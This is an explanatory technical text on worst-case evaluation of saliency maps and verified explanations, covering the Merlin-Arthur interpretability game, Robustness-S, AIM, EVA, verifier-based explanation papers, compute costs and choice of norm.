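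Suppose a contract requires a buyer to report defects within ten working days, and the question is whether a report after 15 days is in time. Merlin keeps the sentence with the deadline. Morgana removes it but leaves the sentence requiring a written report. Training rewards Arthur for answering when he sees Merlin's version. When he sees Morgana's, it rewards him for answering correctly or saying that the document doesn't settle the question.

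The precision formula in Deiseroth and colleagues is the theorem's formula with κ/α = 1 and balanced classes. If completeness and soundness are both 90%, it gives a precision of 0.8, which implies at least 0.28 bits. They divide this lower bound by the information in the model's ordinary answers, which is 0.53 bits for a model with 90% accuracy, to get an "explained information fraction" of 0.52. Another version of the score uses only the questions the model answers correctly from the full document, and it was at least 0.3 on all three of their question-answering datasets.

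In an online article also titled *Bounding Hallucinations*, Parcalabescu, one of the researchers, reports results on five datasets. When the document lacked the necessary evidence, the training reduced wrong answers by 18 to 20 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, which is useful even if the bound in bits is wrong.

It is less clear what the bits measure. The theory requires two classes of input, but here the classes are "the correct answer" and "anything else". The correct answer to every question belongs to the first class, so the label never varies and its entropy is zero, not one bit. The calculation makes more sense if the two classes are documents with the deciding evidence and documents without it, in equal numbers. The score would then describe how well Arthur's behaviour reveals whether the evidence was there, rather than how much of the answer came from the document.

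Parcalabescu also argues that an imperfect choice of sentences can only make the score more conservative. This is true for Merlin, because a better Merlin would raise completeness, but not for Morgana. Suppose two sentences each state the ten-day deadline. Hiding only one changes little, so AtMan may rank both low and Morgana may leave them in place. Arthur then answers correctly, which the paper counts as sound, so a weak Morgana raises the score.

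The article uses a stricter definition, under which Arthur must decline to answer whenever Morgana prepared the document. An answer based on the overlooked sentences now counts as a failure, and so does a correct answer from memory. But AtMan hides sentences one at a time, so it can also miss a combination of remaining sentences that would lead Arthur to a wrong answer. The measured soundness would then be too high under either definition. The article reports that AtMan's choices closely match those of an exhaustive search, which is reassuring for documents short enough to search, but a document of 40 sentences already allows more than a trillion selections.

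## What worst-case evaluation assumes and costs

The accuracy of a worst-case test depends on how well it searches for the worst case. Robustness-S looks for the smallest change to selected features that alters the prediction, AIM copies values from one attack on the whole input, and the Merlin-Arthur theorem assumes a Morgana who always finds a misleading selection if one exists. In practice, all three use the worst case that a computer can find in a reasonable time. The true worst case may be worse, and the difference can change which saliency map scores best.

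### Why the exact answer is out of reach

Many image classifiers consist largely of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. Suppose a classifier's margin, the score of the predicted class minus that of its closest rival, is

1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

and an adversary can set x anywhere between −1 and 1. At most one of the two units is active for any x, so the margin never drops below 0.5 and the prediction is safe.

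One can prove this by splitting the problem into two cases, x ≥ 0 and x < 0. In each case the margin is a straight line, so its lowest point is easy to find. But a network with k units that could be on or off may need up to 2ᵏ cases, which is more than a million for 20 units. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that problems of this kind are NP-hard, and Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues cite that result when they estimate Robustness-S instead of computing it exactly. The exact computation may still be quick for a particular image, but an evaluator can't rely on that.

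### An interval around the true distance

A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the Robustness-S distance, and a failed attack does not prove that no successful change exists. Verification gives a lower bound. A verifier computes a range guaranteed to contain the network's output for every allowed change up to a set size. If the predicted class scores highest throughout that range, the smallest successful change must be larger than that size.

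Verifiers save time by computing a range that is too wide. In the ReLU example, a simple verifier bounds each unit's output between 0 and 1 and subtracts both maxima, which gives a margin of −0.5. It doesn't account for the units never being active together, so it fails to certify a safe prediction. Slower verifiers use branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into cases, as above, until they find a proof or a counterexample or run out of time.

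Here is a made-up comparison of two maps. Only the unhighlighted pixels may change, so a larger distance is better.

| | Verified safe up to | True distance | Attack succeeds at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Map B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Map B is better, but the attack ranks A first because it performs poorly on the pixels that A leaves free. If these distances were for the highlighted pixels, where smaller is better, A would be the better map and the attack would rank B first. An evaluator with both bounds would see that the intervals overlap, so the ranking is unsettled.

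An attack that overestimates distances can distort the ranking if it works better against some masks than others, but not if it overestimates every distance by the same factor. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues chose their attack settings to get the tightest upper bounds they could, and describe such bounds as reasonably tight. They publish no lower bounds that would let readers check this.

### Verified bounds instead of samples

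Fel and colleagues use verification to produce a saliency map. Their method, EVA (Explaining using Verified perturbation Analysis), starts from the "adversarial overlap", the largest lead that any rival class can gain over the predicted class when every pixel may change by up to ε. A verifier bounds this from above by taking the highest possible score of a rival and subtracting the lowest possible score of the predicted class. EVA then fixes one region of the image at its original values and computes the bound again. The region's importance is the drop:

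EVA(region) = bound with everything free − bound with the region fixed.

Suppose the bound for a photograph of a dog is 3.0 with everything free, 0.5 with the head fixed and 2.8 with a patch of grass fixed. Each region's score is the drop in the bound, so the head scores 2.5 and the grass 0.2. Fel and colleagues divide each image into a 12 × 12 grid, so a map requires computing 145 bounds, one for the whole image and one for each cell.

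Each bound covers every change within the limit, which sampling cannot do. But the difference between two upper bounds does not bound the difference between the true values. When the verifier's bound falls from 3.0 to 1.5, the true overlap might fall only from 1.0 to 0.9, because fixing a region also tightens the verifier's bound. EVA's scores therefore mix a region's importance with the slack it adds to the bounds.

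Fel and colleagues also prove that EVA's ranking is optimal for Robustness-S once the highlighted set is large enough to hold every pixel that the closest adversarial change alters. The proof assumes that the bounds are exact. If the closest change alters nearly every pixel, as it does in a linear model whose weights are all non-zero, the result applies only to highlighted sets large enough to hold nearly the whole image.

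The table compares EVA with plain gradients, Greedy-AS, and a version of EVA that samples random changes instead of verifying. "Distance" is the Robustness-S score when only the highlighted features may change, so lower is better, as it is for deletion. Times are for a whole batch of images.

| | Deletion | Insertion | Distance | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, gradient | 0.193 | 0.633 | 0.071 | 0.04 |
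| MNIST, Greedy-AS | 0.260 | 0.497 | 0.061 | 335 |
| MNIST, sampled EVA | 0.101 | 0.621 | 0.067 | 14.4 |
| MNIST, EVA | 0.089 | 0.736 | 0.069 | 1.29 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient | 0.171 | 0.172 | 0.026 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10, Greedy-AS | 0.205 | 0.264 | 0.013 | 4,618 |
| CIFAR-10, sampled EVA | 0.184 | 0.270 | 0.022 | 187 |
| CIFAR-10, EVA | 0.164 | 0.290 | 0.025 | 12.7 |
| ImageNet, gradient | 0.057 | 0.126 | 0.769 | 0.36 |
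| ImageNet, Greedy-AS | 0.088 | 0.047 | 0.612 | 18,005 or 180,056 |
| ImageNet, EVA | 0.070 | 0.289 | 0.758 | 6,454 |

EVA was about 260 times faster than Greedy-AS on MNIST and 360 times faster on CIFAR-10. The paper is inconsistent about whether those batches held 100 or 500 images, but this doesn't affect the ratios. On ImageNet, EVA took about 65 seconds per image for a batch of 100. The paper gives two different times for Greedy-AS on ImageNet, probably because of a misplaced digit.

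EVA does very well on deletion and insertion, at least on the two small datasets. On distance, the measure closest to what EVA calculates, it barely beats the plain gradient, and the sampled version beats it on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Greedy-AS has the best distance score on every dataset, but Fel and colleagues point out that the score and Greedy-AS rely on the same PGD attack. Both therefore miss any damaging change that PGD fails to find.

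They also tried four verifiers on MNIST and report that tighter bounds generally gave better maps. The tightest combination had an average bound of 1.55 and scored best on every measure. Since all four bound the same quantity from above, the loosest verifier's average of 4.58 was too high by at least 3.03. But the second-loosest verifier, which averaged 2.66, did slightly worse than the loosest on every measure.

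Only the crudest verifier could handle networks as large as the ImageNet ones. For these networks, EVA samples random changes to the image, records the lowest and highest value that each unit in a late layer reaches, and verifies only from that layer onwards. The sampled range can miss extreme values, so the result is no longer guaranteed. The range is probably much too narrow, since random changes usually move the output far less than an attack does.

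### The networks that verifiers can handle

Most recent work on verified explanations looks for a set of pixels instead of a map. The set must guarantee that if its pixels keep their values, changing the others by up to ε cannot alter the prediction. For a given set, this turns Robustness-S into a yes-or-no test of whether the distance for the remaining pixels is larger than ε. An evaluator could apply the same test to a map's top-ranked pixels. To find a small set, the usual algorithm starts with all the pixels fixed and tries to free them one at a time, which may take a separate proof for every pixel.

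*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) speeds up the proofs by merging neurons into a smaller network whose output range encloses the original's. Whatever the verifier proves about the small network then holds for the original. If a proof fails because the small network is too coarse, the algorithm splits some of the merged neurons and tries again. The method cut the total time by 36% to 56%, but each explanation still took an average of 122 seconds on MNIST, 20 minutes on CIFAR-10 and almost three hours on a traffic-sign dataset.

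*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) produced verified explanations for a small residual network on CIFAR-10, with five convolutional layers and two linear ones. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on this network. The main stage of the *FAME* method took about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre graphics card. The full procedure removed an average of 241 of the 1,024 pixels from the explanation, leaving about three quarters of the image. The method has to keep any pixel it can't prove irrelevant, so looser bounds lead to larger explanations.

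The largest network in this group has about 230,000 ReLU units and 17.2 million parameters. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, explained its predictions, and those of a smaller network, with a limit of 60 seconds per proof:

| | Standard explanation | With unknowns kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 units, MNIST | 45 minutes | 10 minutes |
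| 25,000 units, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 hours | 19 minutes |
| 230,000 units, MNIST | 4.0 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 230,000 units, CIFAR-10 | 7.1 hours | 1.8 hours |

The standard explanations for the larger network covered 452 of 784 pixels on MNIST and 731 of 1,024 on CIFAR-10. All of these pixels were included because the verifier ran out of time checking them, not because the search had found a damaging change.

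De Palma and colleagues therefore put such pixels in a separate "unknown" group and let them keep changing while the algorithm tests the rest, so attacks can change more pixels at once. On CIFAR-10, attacks now found a damaging change for 467 pixels, and only 266 stayed unknown. The average times for the larger network are rough because they come from only three images per dataset. An ImageNet photograph of the usual size has 50,176 pixels, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image.

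### Counting passes through the network

The compute needed for attack-based tests is easier to estimate. For example, one image with ten saliency maps, ten mask sizes and both removal orders gives 200 masked inputs. A backward pass, which computes gradients, is assumed to take as much compute as two forward passes. The counts exclude the work of producing the maps.

| | Work | Forward-pass equivalents |
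|---|---|---|
| Fixed fill | 200 forward passes | 200 |
| AIM | The same, plus one ten-step attack | 230 |
| Robustness-S, 10 attack steps | 20,000 forward and backward passes | 60,000 |
| Robustness-S, 100 attack steps | 200,000 forward and backward passes | 600,000 |

The AIM row uses Hsieh and colleagues' published settings of ten attack steps and ten mask sizes from 5% to 50%. AIM needs little compute because all the maps share one attack. The evaluator also has to find a size limit that brings accuracy down to chance, and each limit tried requires another attack on every image used for the search.

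Robustness-S needs a new search for every set of pixels. The table is based on a binary search that tries ten limits, which narrows the distance to about a thousandth of the starting range. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues used 100 attack steps, so the last row is closer to their experiments. They compared nine rankings at nine set sizes, which would take 486,000 equivalents per image if they also tried ten limits. The real figure is lower if attacks stop as soon as they succeed.

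At 1,000 forward passes per second, a test on 1,000 images would take just over three minutes with a fixed fill, just under four with AIM and about a week with 100-step Robustness-S. Producing a Greedy-AS map takes longer than testing one. Ten rounds of 5,000 random subsets need 50,000 robustness estimates for one image, consistent with Fel and colleagues' figure of more than 50,000 attacks.

Completeness and soundness, as Gupta and colleagues define them, require a map for every label. One forward pass gives the probabilities of all 1,000 ImageNet labels, so scoring each mask takes no more compute than before, but there are 1,000 times as many masks to score. Testing ten methods at ten mask sizes would take 100,000 forward passes per image. Making the maps can take even more compute. If a mask search takes 300 gradient steps, and each step counts as three forward passes, a single method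 needs the equivalent of 900,000 forward passes per image to cover every label. Covering only the two most likely labels, as Gupta and colleagues did on ImageNet, reduces this to 1,800.

Checking only the labels that would be dangerous takes less computation. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a stop sign, where confusing it with "no passing" is a minor error but confusing it with a 60 km/h limit could be fatal. The user specifies the dangerous label, and the method ranks the pixels by how strongly they push the network towards it. A binary search then finds the longest run of top-ranked pixels that can all change by ε without the dangerous label's score reaching the predicted label's. This takes about 10 proofs for 1,024 features.

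Wang and colleagues write that the classification "persists", but the core condition guarantees only that "stop" ranks above "60", so a third label could still outrank both.

The Merlin-Arthur game moves most of the computation into training. An ordinary training step takes one forward and one backward pass, or 3 forward-pass equivalents per image. Arthur learns from two selections per image, which takes 6. If Merlin and Morgana are networks of the same size as Arthur, they add 3 each, so a training step takes about four times as much compute as an ordinary one. If each of them instead runs a 300-step search on every image, it takes about 600 times as much. These estimates also rest on rough assumptions, but they suggest why trained selectors are attractive for large datasets, even though a search adapts better to each image.

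### The choice of norm and size limit

The result also depends on how the evaluator measures the size of a change. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues use Euclidean length, whereas EVA limits the largest change to any one pixel. The two measures can rank maps differently even in a linear model. Suppose four features have weights 6, 4, 4 and 1, and the class changes when the score falls by 1. Map P highlights the features with weights 6 and 1, and map Q highlights the two with weight 4. Only the highlighted features may change, so the better map is the one that needs a smaller change to flip the class. P is better by Euclidean length (about 0.164 versus 0.177), but Q is better by the largest change to any one feature (0.125 versus about 0.143).

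| | Euclidean length | Largest single change |
|---|---|---|
| Map P | 1/√37 ≈ 0.164 | 1/7 ≈ 0.143 |
| Map Q | 1/√32 ≈ 0.177 | 1/8 = 0.125 |

P wins when the limit is on Euclidean length, because one large weight produces most of its effect, but Q wins when the limit applies to each feature separately, because both of its features can then contribute fully. The model itself doesn't determine which measure is right.

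Distances from two papers are comparable only if both are measured at the same stage of preprocessing. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues divide each colour channel of an ImageNet image by its standard deviation, about 0.225, before classification. A change measured after that division is about 4.4 times as long as the same change measured on the original scale from 0 to 1.

For MNIST, the limits on pixel changes in the verification papers range from 0.05 in *FAME* to 0.5 in EVA. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.5 lets an adversary erase the digit by turning every pixel mid-grey, so the adversarial test includes the grey fill it was supposed to replace. Boumazouza and colleagues note that as the limit grows, verified bounds get looser, while attacks succeed more often because larger changes are allowed. At an intermediate limit, both verification and attacks may fail.

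### Attacks that fail for the wrong reason

A fixed fill needs only the model's outputs, but PGD needs its gradients, which a company that sells access to a model may not provide. An evaluator can estimate a gradient by changing each input value slightly in turn, but with the 150,528 values of an ImageNet photograph, a ten-step attack would take about 1.5 million forward passes. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues mention attacks that use only the model's decisions and so also work on decision trees.

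Gradients can also exist but give the attack no direction. Suppose a classifier first rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels. A tiny change to a pixel almost never alters the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD stays where it started. The attack then fails on every set of pixels, and Robustness-S gives all the maps the same large distance, although a slightly bigger change might fool the classifier. An evaluator can catch this by computing the gradient as if the rounding step weren't there, or by checking whether random changes ever affect the prediction more than the attack does.

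Short attacks fail more often than long ones. De Palma and colleagues begin with a ten-step PGD attack from one random starting point, which takes about as much effort as AIM's attack. If it fails, they can try again from 128 points in a narrower region around the best result so far, and their verifier runs 500-step attacks as it splits the problem. AIM's size limit prevents complete failure on the whole input, but an attack on a particular set of pixels can still fail completely.

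Developers trained both networks in the timing table, and the residual network in *FAME*, to resist attacks. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues warn that verification often gives loose bounds for networks trained in the ordinary way, so the sizes reported above are probably optimistic for most classifiers in use. Training a more robust copy doesn't help an evaluator judge maps of the original, because the copy is a different network. Retraining causes the same problem in ROAR.

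### Whether the worst case could occur

Limiting the size of a change to an input doesn't make the result plausible. For text, Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues alter the vectors that represent words, and a slightly altered vector usually matches no word in the vocabulary, so a user usually couldn't type the input that determines the score. The problem is less clear for images. De Palma and colleagues show an MNIST digit for which the pixels with damaging changes outline a recognisable change into another digit, but that network was trained to resist attacks.

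*Explaining, Fast and Slow* shows how much stricter the worst case is than ordinary variation. It tested two methods, Anchors and SIS, that pick a set of pixels and check by sampling whether the prediction holds when the other pixels change. The verifier confirmed only 25% of the Anchors sets and 22% of the SIS sets on MNIST, and 3% and 0% on CIFAR-10. The paper counts the rest as insufficient. But a set fails verification even if only one in a million random changes alters the prediction, and Anchors is designed only to achieve a high success rate under sampling.

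Worst-case evaluation makes sense for a stop sign, because someone might put stickers on it to fool a car. It is less useful to a radiologist who wants to know which part of a scan led to a diagnosis, because no opponent is choosing the pixel values. A map that ranks well against the worst possible change may rank badly against the blur and noise that scanners produce.
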